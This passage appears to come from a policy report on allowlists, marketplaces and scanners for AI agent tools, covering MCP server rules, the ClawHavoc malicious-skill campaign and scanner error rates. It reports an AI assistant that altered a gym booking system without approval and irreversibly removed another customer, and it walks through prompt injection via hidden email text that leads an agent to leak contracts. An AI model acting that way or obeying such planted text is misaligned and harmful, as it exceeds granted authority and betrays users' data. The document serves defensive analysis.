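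A better test would compare similar organisations with and without application control, or the same computers before and after it is introduced. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 192 government entities, but such a survey shows which defences are in place, not how many attacks each one stopped. Adoption is also uneven across the federal government, according to IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight*, so a recommendation may protect fewer computers than it appears to.

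Allowlists probably still provide some benefit, because malware that never starts cannot steal anything. The size of that benefit is unknown. The reasoning applies best to ordinary malware on centrally managed computers, and is weaker when an attacker can do the damage with software the employer has already approved.

### Managed tool lists for agents

Employers now also use allowlists to control which tools their staff's agents can reach. A programmer who wants a coding agent to read the company's bug reports can connect it to an MCP server, often by adding a few lines to a settings file. Vendors often call a ready-made link of this kind a connector. Employers can set central rules for these connections in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's code editor VS Code, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The settings below are based on the vendors' documentation from around the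 start of 2026.

| Product | What the rule matches | Default | Who can override the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The server's name or ID in a registry the employer chooses | Business accounts cannot use MCP servers until an administrator enables them, and can then use any server | Administrators, and users who edit a configuration file to get past the name check |
| VS Code | Whether the server comes from the chosen registry (administrators can also allow all servers or none) | All servers allowed, with a prompt before a new one starts | Administrators, through the firm's device management |
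| Claude Code | The server's name, its web address or the exact command that starts it | All servers allowed | Administrators, and users who add entries of their own, unless the central list is exclusive |

In Claude Code, users can connect to every server if an administrator sets no allowlist, but to none if the allowlist is empty. Claude Code blocks a server that is on both the allowlist and the blocklist. Administrators can also supply a fixed set of servers and prevent users from adding others.

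A rule that matches server names has the same flaw as one that matches filenames. In Claude Code, the user chooses a server's name when adding it, so a rule that approves "bug-tracker" approves any server given that name. This may be enough to keep careful employees from connecting the wrong server by accident, but it will not stop someone who wants to bypass the rule, and ASD would not accept such a check for ordinary programs.

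An address rule is more useful because it ties approval to a particular site. *MCP-38* describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer, and it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. An employer that had restricted connections to a few trusted addresses would have been much less exposed. But an address does not identify the code behind it, and MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so an address rule does not protect against a rug pull by the operator of an approved server.

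Command rules apply to servers that run on the employee's computer. Many common commands download the newest version of a package each time, so an employer that approves the command also approves future versions of the package. Naming a fixed version in the command helps, but then the administrator has to update the rule with every release, as with a hash. Hash rules have no practical equivalent for remote servers, because the employer never receives the program.

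ASD's guidance on ordinary software does not count a portal of approved applications as application control, because employees may still be able to run software from elsewhere. A company catalogue of recommended MCP servers has the same limitation if agents can connect to servers outside it, as the VS Code and Claude Code defaults allow. Even a strict list of MCP servers does not stop an agent that can run terminal commands from contacting a website or starting a program without MCP, so the employer needs separate rules for commands and network access.

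### How approved tools can leak data

Suppose the office manager's employer has approved two tools for her agent, one that reads and sends email and one that opens files in the company's shared folders. The security team has checked both, and the agent can use no other tools.

A manager might ask her agent to summarise the morning's email, which includes a message that appears to come from a toner supplier. Below its price list, the message has a request in white text on a white background to confirm the account by replying with the firm's current supplier contracts. The agent reads the message with the email tool, treats the hidden text as an instruction, opens the contracts with the file tool, and sends them with the email tool. Each step uses an approved tool as its maker intended, so a scan of either tool would find nothing wrong, and the log would show normal use by an approved agent.

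*MCP-38* calls this pattern a parasitic toolchain and cites a real case from early 2025. Attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of the files, the text led the assistant to use a second tool to copy sensitive data out of private repositories.

ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a similar danger in purchasing. In its hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone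 without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them.

The leak in the toner example depends on the agent being able to read text from outsiders, open private files and send data out of the company. The programmer Simon Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An employer that checks tools one at a time for its allowlist will miss the risk, because it comes from the combination. The employer therefore has to review all of each agent's tools together, and repeat the review when someone adds another.

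### Limits on data, actions and spending

Taking away any one of the three abilities would have stopped this leak. The employer could let the agent open only the folder for office supplies, which holds no contracts. It could let the agent email only colleagues, or have it draft replies for the manager to send herself. Each limit has gaps. For example, an agent that cannot email outsiders might still copy a contract into a folder that a supplier can open, so limits on sharing data have to cover every tool the agent could use to share it.

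ASD also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts. An attacker who takes over a component later can exploit the old approval, so software should check each request again, including who made it and what it would change. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the agency recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, along with logging, isolation and giving agents more autonomy only gradually. But frequent requests for approval can cause "consent fatigue", which *MCP-38* lists as a threat. A manager who has to confirm 50 actions a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only in cases such as an attachment going to a new address.

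Spending is easier to limit because the harm can be measured in money. Suppose the firm allows its agent to spend 100 dollars per order and 300 dollars per month, and only at shops the firm already uses. The toner order, at under 80 dollars, goes through. A successful attack could waste at most 300 dollars a month, probably on goods that the shop would take back. The card company or the firm's payment software should enforce the limit, because if it exists only as an instruction to the agent, the hidden text that misleads the agent may also cause it to ignore the limit.

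ASD takes a similar view of prompt injection in general. In September 2026, iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that the agency was urging controls on the harness, the ordinary software that passes the model's requests to tools.

These limits are also needed when there is no attacker. In August 2026, ASD (2026) highlighted an Australian news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. An employer might well have approved a booking tool for that assistant, but the tool would have prevented the harm only if it refused changes to other people's bookings.

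The gym case suggests that employers should not rely on an agent to respect a limit it can get round. An agent that has to order toner needs internet access, but the employer can restrict it to a few websites, enforce the restriction in the network rather than in the agent's instructions, and give the agent an account with few permissions on each site.

ASD and its partner agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. Few employers that have bought agents to read email or work on company code can be following that advice fully, which makes limits on those agents more important.

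### Competition and vendor defaults

Competition concerns are weaker when an employer restricts its own systems than when a phone maker restricts its customers' phones. The employer owns the data and suffers the harm from a leak. It also suffers much of the harm from excessive caution, because its staff lose a useful tool. An agent maker that one employer turns away can still sell to thousands of others, whereas one that Apple turns away loses access to most iPhone users. Most employers also have no rival agent to protect. Those that do, such as AI developers that ban competitors' coding agents in their own offices, still control only a small share of the market. Employers can still make mistakes, and employees may be unable to appeal a refusal, but one firm's bad list is unlikely to shut any agent maker out of the market.

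That reasoning assumes that employers make their own decisions. Many will accept the list that comes with the product, because reviewing tools takes staff time. If thousands of administrators keep the vendor's registry, the vendor has in effect decided for all of them, and a company whose tool is not in the registry has to persuade each employer separately to add it. Microsoft owns GitHub and VS Code and also sells office software and agents. It could gain from a catalogue that lets users add its own connectors with one click while a rival's connectors have to go through a security review. The incentive alone does not show that Microsoft has done this.

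Application control shows how such an advantage can arise without any intent to exclude. ASD's basic rules for AppLocker, an older Windows tool, approve packaged apps and installers only if Microsoft has signed them. ASD sells no software, and trusting the operating system's maker is a reasonable starting point, but Microsoft's competitors are at a disadvantage because an administrator has to add a rule to allow their packaged apps. Sedgewick and colleagues advise organisations to consider the operating system's built-in controls first, because they cost little extra and are easier to manage. That is sensible advice for a busy security team, but it also gives the operating system's maker more influence over what the team approves.

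Bundling can increase the advantage. If an employer already pays for an office suite that includes an agent and a set of approved connectors, a rival agent has to be worth a second subscription and a second security review, though the review may be entirely justified. The vendor's default is much easier to defend if the employer can switch registries freely and apply the same rules to every connector than if the vendor charges extra to use another registry or exempts its own connectors from the rules it offers administrators.

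## The ClawHub skill marketplace

ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills that opened in January 2026, at first accepted almost everything. It serves OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw began as a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It became hugely popular in late January, when ClawHub still did not review the code of new skills.

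A skill is usually a folder with a SKILL.md file containing plain-language instructions for the agent to do a job. Some skills also include scripts. A skill runs with the agent's permissions, so on a typical OpenClaw installation it can run commands, read files and stored passwords, and send messages in the user's name. The security company Snyk (2026) reported that developers needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old to publish a skill. Submissions rose from under 50 a day in mid-January to over 500 a day in early February.

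### The ClawHavoc campaign

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. The security company Koi exposed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the attackers offered skills that people were likely to search for, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers. In professional-looking documentation, they told users to install another program first, which was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. They advertised seventeen of the skills as ways to connect an agent to Google's email, calendar and documents, so the office manager could easily have picked one. Human app reviewers are best placed to notice this kind of social engineering.

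The damage is hard to measure. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) puts it at 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 malicious packages that were still online when it wrote its report. A download does not always lead to a theft, and attackers can inflate download counts to make a skill look popular.

ClawHub's maintainers removed many of the skills by hand, but Snyk found eight confirmed malicious ones still available on 5 February. Steinberger also added a reporting feature that hides any skill that three different users report. The rule works quickly and takes little effort to run, but three people could use it to hide a competitor's skill.

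### Counting the malicious skills

Koi and Antiy published different totals within three weeks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, by Snyk researchers Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), gives a much lower total.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious | Skills examined | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 341 (11.9%) | 2,857 | Every skill then on ClawHub |
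| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | not given | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | 76 (1.9%) | 3,984 | Flagged skills that staff had time to confirm |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 (about 7.7%) | over 10,700 | Koi's running total |

Antiy reported 1,184 packages eleven days before Koi reported its figure of 824, so the three numbers are not successive stages of one count. Li, Shu and colleagues mistakenly present 1,184 as a later total, reached as the investigation widened. Antiy searched ClawHub's stored history and traced all 1,184 packages to twelve accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 of them. Because Antiy counted packages, its total may also include several versions of the same skill.

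These totals all overstate the number of different attacks. Of the 341 skills in Koi's first audit, 335 appeared to come from one campaign and used nearly identical tactics. Yang, Ying and colleagues later examined 703 malicious skills from public marketplaces and had only 193 left after removing duplicates (*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 2026).

Estimates of how common malicious skills were also vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, identified 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9%. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for the first few weeks. Koi, Antiy and Snyk all sell or promote products that detect malicious skills, so they benefit from alarming numbers, but Koi published the names of all 341 skills, which lets others check its count.

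Snyk's figure of 36.8% is the share of skills with a security flaw of any kind, 1,467 in total. Snyk's headline reported these as 1,467 malicious payloads and said that 36% of skills contained prompt injection. Many of the flaws are ordinary features that carry some risk. For example, a skill counts as flawed if it reads public web pages, because hostile text on a page could reach the agent, or if it has access to a bank account. The technical report found signs of prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills and at least one critical problem in 13.4%. Staff confirmed 76 skills as malicious, about one for every 19 in the headline's count of malicious payloads.

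### The scanners ClawHub added

*ClawHub Security Signals*, written by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the three kinds of scanner that ClawHub was running on its skills by 31 May. VirusTotal checks a skill's files against the malware signatures of about 70 antivirus engines. Static analysis searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as commands that delete files, without running anything. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model that judges whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose and whether the skill asks for too much access.

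An AI judge, which was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for nearly all skills, then considers the scanner results together with the publisher's record and other context. Of 67,453 skills, it rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. A "suspicious" rating means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. The process is also meant to include a digital signature for approved skills, but ClawHub had not introduced one.

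Other marketplaces check skills less than ClawHub does. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, or for the smaller skills.rest.

### Why plain-language instructions are hard to classify

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the format itself. A skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so a scanner cannot treat instructions as a warning sign the way it might in an email. ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on that OpenAI shut down in April 2024, each had to declare a fixed set of operations, and OpenAI reviewed them before listing them. Skills have no such binding declaration, so a scanner has much less to compare their behaviour with.

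Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets and, as its last step, instructs the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill can steal the file this way without any malicious code. But a legitimate skill that used a real validation service might contain almost the same instruction. To tell them apart, a scanner would need information about who runs the address and whether the user expects her data to go there.

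ClawHub's data show that a skill's actions alone reveal little about whether it is safe. SkillSpector flagged a possible data leak in 1,196 skills that the AI judge rated clean and in 996 that it rated suspicious. An email summariser that posts to the user's chat channel, for example, sends data out because the user wants it to. The judge rated a Roku television controller suspicious although a well-known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill could take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its description did not make clear. It was a genuine tool with poor documentation, and neither "safe" nor "malicious" describes it well.

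### Disagreement, missed cases and false alarms

The three scanners on ClawHub rarely flagged the same skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of skills, but only one scanner flagged 81.9% of those, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the whole collection. Of the 206 skills that the AI judge rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206, which the judge rated malicious based on other evidence.

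Much of this disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things. A marketplace that used only VirusTotal or only static analysis would miss about 90% of the skills that the other two scanners flag, and one that used only SkillSpector would miss about 30%. No human checked the final verdicts in the released data, so these counts don't show which scanner is right. SkillSpector and the judge both rely on language models, so they may make the same mistakes.

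Measuring a scanner's accuracy requires skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, used 78 skills from ClawHub that they classed as malicious and 22 harmless ones. VirusTotal missed 63 of the 78, and ClawScan, ClawHub's own scanner, missed 49. Of the 19 skills that involved prompt injection, VirusTotal caught none and ClawScan caught three.

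Hossain and colleagues' own system has a language model read each skill in full, then runs the suspicious ones on an isolated computer. It flagged all 78 and none of the harmless skills, but they designed both the system and the test. Some of the 78 seem to be vulnerable rather than malicious. One of their main examples is a social media skill that misbehaves when someone feeds it hostile input, so a malware scanner is not clearly wrong to pass it. The share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on which of four AI models they used.

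Yang and colleagues ran a larger test with 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They checked the labels of the skills from real marketplaces and confirmed only 95 of the 157 that an earlier study had called malicious. They then tested six scanners, running the AI-based ones with three different models. The ranges below show how much the results varied by model.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
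|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rule engine | Fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | Rules and AI | 5.8–31.3% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | AI | 12.5–20.2% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-scanner, from Cisco | Rules and AI | 4.9–11.9% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skill-vetter, from the community | AI | 5.4–7.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

ClawHub's rule engine never blocked a harmless skill, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. The scanners that use AI caught far more but also raised more false alarms. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, a small open model, had the best overall result, missing 7.0% of the malicious skills and blocking 6.3% of the harmless ones. No marketplace in the study uses skill-vetter. Most of the test skills were synthetic, and results tended to be worse on skills from real marketplaces.

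The most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords and similar data, which accounted for 36% of the findings that Yang and colleagues analysed. A skill that makes phone calls for its user, for instance, failed because it sent its access key to the phone service that had issued it, which is how such services normally identify their customers. Many of the missed cases were errors of judgement. AI-Infra-Guard missed 412 malicious skills across the three models, but in 324 of those cases it had detected the harmful behaviour and then dismissed it. Such errors may be easier to fix than failing to detect the behaviour at all. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its average score improved in eight of nine settings.

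A correct warning also has to reach whoever decides whether to run the skill. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner had both marked a skill as suspicious, but the agent received neither warning. It ran the skill and tried to install a trading program unrelated to its task. The installation failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights.

### How often a flag is right

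Yang and colleagues also collected ClawHub's scan reports for 85,130 skills. SkillSpector reported at least one high-risk finding for 50.4% of the skills, and AI-Infra-Guard did so for 28.0%. How many of these flagged skills are malicious depends on the base rate (the share of all skills that are malicious).

If 11.9% of skills are malicious, as in Koi's first audit, then 1,000 skills include 119 malicious ones, and SkillSpector flags 504. Even if it flags all 119, the other 385 flagged skills are harmless, so at most 24% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of skills are malicious, at most 10 of the 504 flags are correct.

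| Share of skills that are malicious | Most SkillSpector flags that can be right | Most AI-Infra-Guard flags that can be right |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9% | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

These figures combine data from different dates. Koi found its 11.9% at the height of the campaign, while the scan reports come from a later crawl, when ClawHub was about 30 times as large. The true share at the time of the crawl is unknown, but 1% may well be closer to it than 11.9%. SkillSpector's makers describe its findings as advice about risk rather than accusations, so the calculation applies to a user or marketplace that refuses every skill with a high-risk finding.

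A more accurate scanner has the same problem to a lesser degree. If $p$ is the share of skills that are malicious, $r$ the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches and $f$ the share of harmless skills that it blocks, then the share of its blocks that are right is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter blocks 93.0% of malicious skills ($r$ = 0.930) and 6.3% of harmless ones ($f$ = 0.063). In Yang and colleagues' test, where 60% of the skills were malicious, about 96% of its blocks were correct. If 11.9% of skills were malicious, about 67% of its blocks would be correct, and at 1% only about 13% would be. In a marketplace of 85,130 skills with 1% malicious, it would block about 790 of the 851 malicious skills and about 5,300 harmless ones. Automatic blocking might still be sensible for something as dangerous as a skill that steals passwords, but thousands of honest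 developers would need a way to appeal.

### How MCP registries compare

Users find MCP servers through registries, which have similar weaknesses. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries and found weak vetting and weak ownership checks. Smithery and npm store the servers' files, while mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP mainly link to files kept elsewhere.

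A registry that stores a file can scan it and see when it changes. A registry that only lists a link has to keep checking who controls the linked site, and Li and Gao found no registries doing this continuously. Some server owners had also exposed their access credentials in setup examples on mcp.so, which would let a stranger alter a server that was harmless when listed. Li and Gao ran their own scanner on servers from the four link-based registries and found 833 with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Most of these servers were probably built carelessly rather than maliciously, so the 833 figure isn't comparable with Koi's count of 341 malicious skills.

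Remote MCP servers also depend heavily on Cloudflare's network. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 servers listed by Smithery and the official MCP registry. Of the 76 that responded, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the companies' squared shares, was 0.736, above the 0.25 that Sohail uses as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. An index of 1 would mean that every server was on one company's network.

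The sample is too small and lopsided to describe the whole market. Smithery accounted for 56 of the 76 servers, and it hosts all of them under one web domain. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, then only nine of the 20 servers from the official registry are. Cloudflare also relays traffic to servers that other companies run, so the index is a better measure of how many tools a Cloudflare failure could cut off than of who controls them.

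Smithery's hosting affects vetting more directly. It required a login for 53 of its 56 servers, which protects them from strangers but keeps outside researchers from reading their tool descriptions. Sohail could scan only seven of the 76 servers, all seven from the official registry, and found nothing harmful. Anyone can download and inspect a ClawHub skill, which let Koi find the campaign within days.

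### What would have stopped the campaign

Whether identity checks would have worked depends on who opened the twelve accounts. Antiy describes attackers who registered as developers. In that case, identity checks would have made each account harder to open and easier to trace. Tencent, however, calls them compromised accounts, which suggests that the attackers had taken them over from real publishers. A check at registration would then have verified the publishers rather than the attackers. Identity checks also deprive honest hobbyists of anonymity and may require them to pay a fee, although a platform can ease the requirements for them, as Google plans to do.

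A limit on uploads might have achieved more with fewer drawbacks. If ClawHub had allowed each account five new skills a day, the seven accounts could have published at most 35 malicious skills on 31 January instead of 386. Few honest developers publish more than five skills a day. The attackers could have opened more accounts, so the limit would work best with a check on new publishers.

Scanning would probably have caught most of ClawHavoc because its skills were so alike. Once someone had confirmed that one was malicious, a search for similar skills, like the one Apple now runs on apps, could have found hundreds more. More careful attackers would be harder to catch. Li, Wu and colleagues report that another campaign in the wider skills ecosystem reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026, months after ClawHavoc had made the danger widely known.

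Scanning skills costs much less than having people review them. At the prices Yang and colleagues give, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 could check all 85,130 skills for about $100. With GPT-5.4, it would cost about $43,000 and produce more false alarms. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise marketplaces to hold any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. At 500 submissions a day and their rate of 13.4%, that would mean 67 reviews a day, which two people could handle at 15 minutes each. If ClawHub held every skill with a high-risk finding from SkillSpector, it would need about eight reviewers. With fewer, small developers would wait in a growing queue.

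If ClawHub had barred every skill until a person approved it, it would have kept out nearly all of the ClawHavoc campaign. Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, which suggests that a short list of well-known skills can be fairly safe. But a list that short would exclude almost every skill on ClawHub, and new skills could not become popular without being listed first. Developers could still publish on SkillsMP or skills.rest, so a refusal would hurt them less than a refusal by Apple hurts app developers, but users who followed them there would get no scanning. OpenClaw could prevent this by refusing to load unlisted skills, but its maintainers would then have much the same power over skill developers that Apple has over app developers. Upload limits and a search for copies would probably have stopped most of ClawHavoc, so this campaign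 alone would not justify such a restriction under the proportionality test.

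## AI developers' tool directories and limits on outside software

OpenClaw users can install skills from anywhere, but most people use an assistant that one company builds and runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide which outside tools to list in their assistants. Anthropic and Google also restrict which outside programs customers can use with their subscriptions. All three companies make their own agents, so some of the software they screen competes with their products.

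### Getting listed

OpenAI opened the ChatGPT directory to outside developers on 17 December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It now calls the listed products plugins, a name it also used for the add-ons it shut down in 2024. A plugin today contains an MCP server, skills or both.

If the toner shop wants to let ChatGPT users search its catalogue, it can submit a plugin by following the steps in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. The shop verifies its identity as a business and puts a code from OpenAI on its web domain to prove that it controls the server. It also supplies a demo account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should refuse. Software scans the tools, and OpenAI's review team then decides whether to approve the plugin.

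Anthropic asks for less at the start than OpenAI does. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a server by providing a company name, a contact, a privacy policy and seven confirmations that the developer follows Anthropic's rules. Anthropic does not require proof that the developer owns the server's domain, so an impostor could probably get into its directory more easily than into OpenAI's. Software scans the submission and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Anthropic then picks some connectors that look especially useful and gives them a slower review, in which people test every tool and can award a "Verified" label. Developers cannot apply for that review. Anthropic tells users that verification "isn't a security audit".

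Google has no public process for applying to add outside software to its consumer Gemini app, according to *How to get your MCP server into Google Gemini* by Tallyfy, a company that sells workflow software. Google instead negotiates with chosen partners such as Canva and Instacart. Zapier counted about 18 outside apps in Gemini in August 2026, compared with hundreds in Claude and ChatGPT. *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* (Lowe, 2026) announced more partners that month, including the notetaker Granola. A proposed class action filed on 30 July accuses Granola of recording meetings without telling most participants (PPC Land, 2026). The accusation is unproven, but outsiders cannot tell what Google checked before it chose the company.

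Google took the opposite approach with Gemini CLI, a tool for programmers. Its extension gallery automatically indexes public GitHub projects and ranks them by GitHub stars, as PlexusOne explains. Google's *Browse Extensions* warns that Google "does not vet, endorse, or guarantee" them. In June 2026, Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for most individual users.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini app |
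|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get listed | Verified individuals and businesses | Anyone on a paid Claude plan | Partners that Google chooses |
| Review time | No estimate, and no faster reviews on request | Varies with the queue | Not given |
| Placement | OpenAI chooses which plugins appear on the main pages | By usage | Not given |
| Removal | At any time, for any reason, without notice | At any time, for any reason | Not given |
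| Challenging a decision | Reply to the decision email | Feedback in the developer portal, and an email address for escalations | Not given |

Approval does not guarantee that anyone will see the product. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* states that users can find most plugins only through a direct link or by searching for the name. Anthropic ranks connectors by usage, which is more predictable but favours those that are already popular. It promises free listing and the same review process for everyone, though it makes rare exceptions to its terms for strategic partners.

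OpenAI comes fairly close to what Zhang and Xu want from a certifier, since it publishes detailed rules, tells developers which checks they failed and accepts appeals. But it weakens these protections by reserving the right to remove a plugin for any reason, so a developer could follow every rule and still lose its listing. Anthropic reserves the same right and accepts no liability for using it.

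### Safety rules and later changes

Many of the rules address recognisable harms. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid plugins to collect card details, health records, government identity numbers or passwords. Anthropic bars tools from reading Claude's memory, the user's chat history or uploaded files. Both companies ban hidden instructions, and both ban tool descriptions that steer the model away from competing tools. The ban on steering protects users as well as rivals, because the model uses these descriptions to select which tool to call.

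Anthropic also rejects any tool that can both read and change data. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time, but always asks before using one that can change or delete something. A developer could label a combined tool read-only, and Claude might then delete a file without asking, whereas the labels on separate tools are easier to check.

OpenAI partly guards against rug pulls by scanning each published MCP server daily and comparing its tools with the approved versions. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks, and ChatGPT keeps a tool's old description until the rewritten one passes. The shop therefore could not add a "send email" tool to its plugin overnight. But the daily comparison might not detect a change to the code on the shop's own server that made it record every query for an advertiser. Anthropic also reviews listed software after approval,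 but it warns users that a developer can change a connector's tools at any time.

None of these checks would prevent the leak of supplier contracts through approved email and file tools, because the hostile text arrives in an email.

### Commercial restrictions

OpenAI says plugins should do something its products cannot already do. The rule has no obvious connection to safety, and it could protect OpenAI's features from competition. Plugins must keep meeting the guidelines to stay listed, so a new ChatGPT feature that duplicates an established plugin could in principle put that plugin in breach. If OpenAI only wants to avoid clutter, it could rank near-duplicates lower, which would still let users choose them.

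Plugins may sell physical goods but not digital ones. The toner shop can offer toner through ChatGPT but not a subscription to printer software, and a software company cannot link to a page where users buy an upgrade. Developers dislike similar restrictions in Apple's App Store on directing users to buy elsewhere. The plugin sends the office manager to the shop's own website to pay for the toner. Only selected marketplaces can use OpenAI's built-in checkout, which makes buying from them more convenient than buying from a small shop.

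Both companies exclude tools that transfer money, and Anthropic also excludes those that carry out financial transactions for users. The safety argument for these exclusions is strong, because an agent that obeys hidden instructions could send a payment that nobody can recover. A spending limit might be enough for small purchases, but neither company could easily enforce one on a tool that runs on someone else's server. Anthropic also refuses tools whose main purpose is to generate images, video or audio with AI. It gives no reason in the policy, so the concern could be deepfakes, cost or something else.

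OpenAI also rejects unofficial connectors, which link to a service without its owner's permission. Anthropic similarly requires developers to connect only to services they own or have the right to provide access to. These rules make impersonation and stolen logins less likely. They also let a company such as Slack keep its data out of both directories by withholding permission, even if its customers want the connection.

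### Adding unlisted tools

Users can often add a tool themselves if a directory refuses to list it. In Claude, they paste in the server's address, and Anthropic labels the connector "Custom" and does not review it. Scripps AI Enablement reports that free accounts can have only one custom connector.

ChatGPT users have to tick a box under a risk warning to connect an unlisted MCP server. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, only administrators or people they authorise can use the feature on business accounts, and subscribers to the individual Pro plan can connect unlisted servers only to read data. However, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a "powerful but dangerous" mode that gives subscribers to Pro and the cheaper Plus plan full read and write access.

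Google added the option to Spark, the agent in the Gemini app, on 29 June 2026, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). ZoomInfo lists conditions including a paid personal account, a US location, use of English and a setting that lets Google save the user's activity. The minimum age of 18 may be a safety measure, but the requirement to save activity has nothing to do with whether an outside server is safe.

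For individual users, these directories work more like catalogues with warnings than like allowlists, which limits the damage from a wrongful refusal. A developer that OpenAI turns away can still send customers its server address, which is much more than an iPhone developer can do in most countries. But many customers will not bother to use the address, and those who do go without whatever protection the review provides.

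### Subscriptions in outside programs

AI developers also decide which programs can use their models, and on what pricing terms. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a usage allowance, while users of the API, the connection for outside software, pay by the token (a small piece of text). Heavy users pay much less with a subscription, so many connected theirs to OpenClaw or to coding programs such as OpenCode.

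凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), from a Chinese news site, traces how Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscription limits in outside software. Early in 2026, it changed its servers so that OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and OpenClaw suddenly lost access. In mid-February, it revised its terms to restrict subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai. Anthropic then told customers by email that from 4 April they could no longer use "Claude subscription limits for third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". Subscribers could keep using these programs if they paid for the extra usage by the token.

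Anthropic's main reason was capacity. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). 凤凰网 cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time. According to The Next Web (2026), one copy running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of service at API prices, while the most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month. At $1,000 a day, a month's use would cost $30,000. These figures overstate Anthropic's loss, because API prices are higher than the cost of running the model and subscriptions already had usage caps. Still, most people use only part of their allowance, and an agent that runs through the night can use all of it.

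Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar also cited reliability in January. He said outside programs sent unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code provides, which made problems hard to investigate and sometimes led to account bans. Anthropic could have addressed this by approving outside programs that send the same data.

These limits are not mainly about safety. Anthropic lets OpenClaw use the same models as long as the user pays by the token, and paying more does not make an agent safer. A rate limit would have dealt with the shortage of capacity, and a charge for heavy use would have covered the cost. Anthropic could have applied both equally to its own programs.

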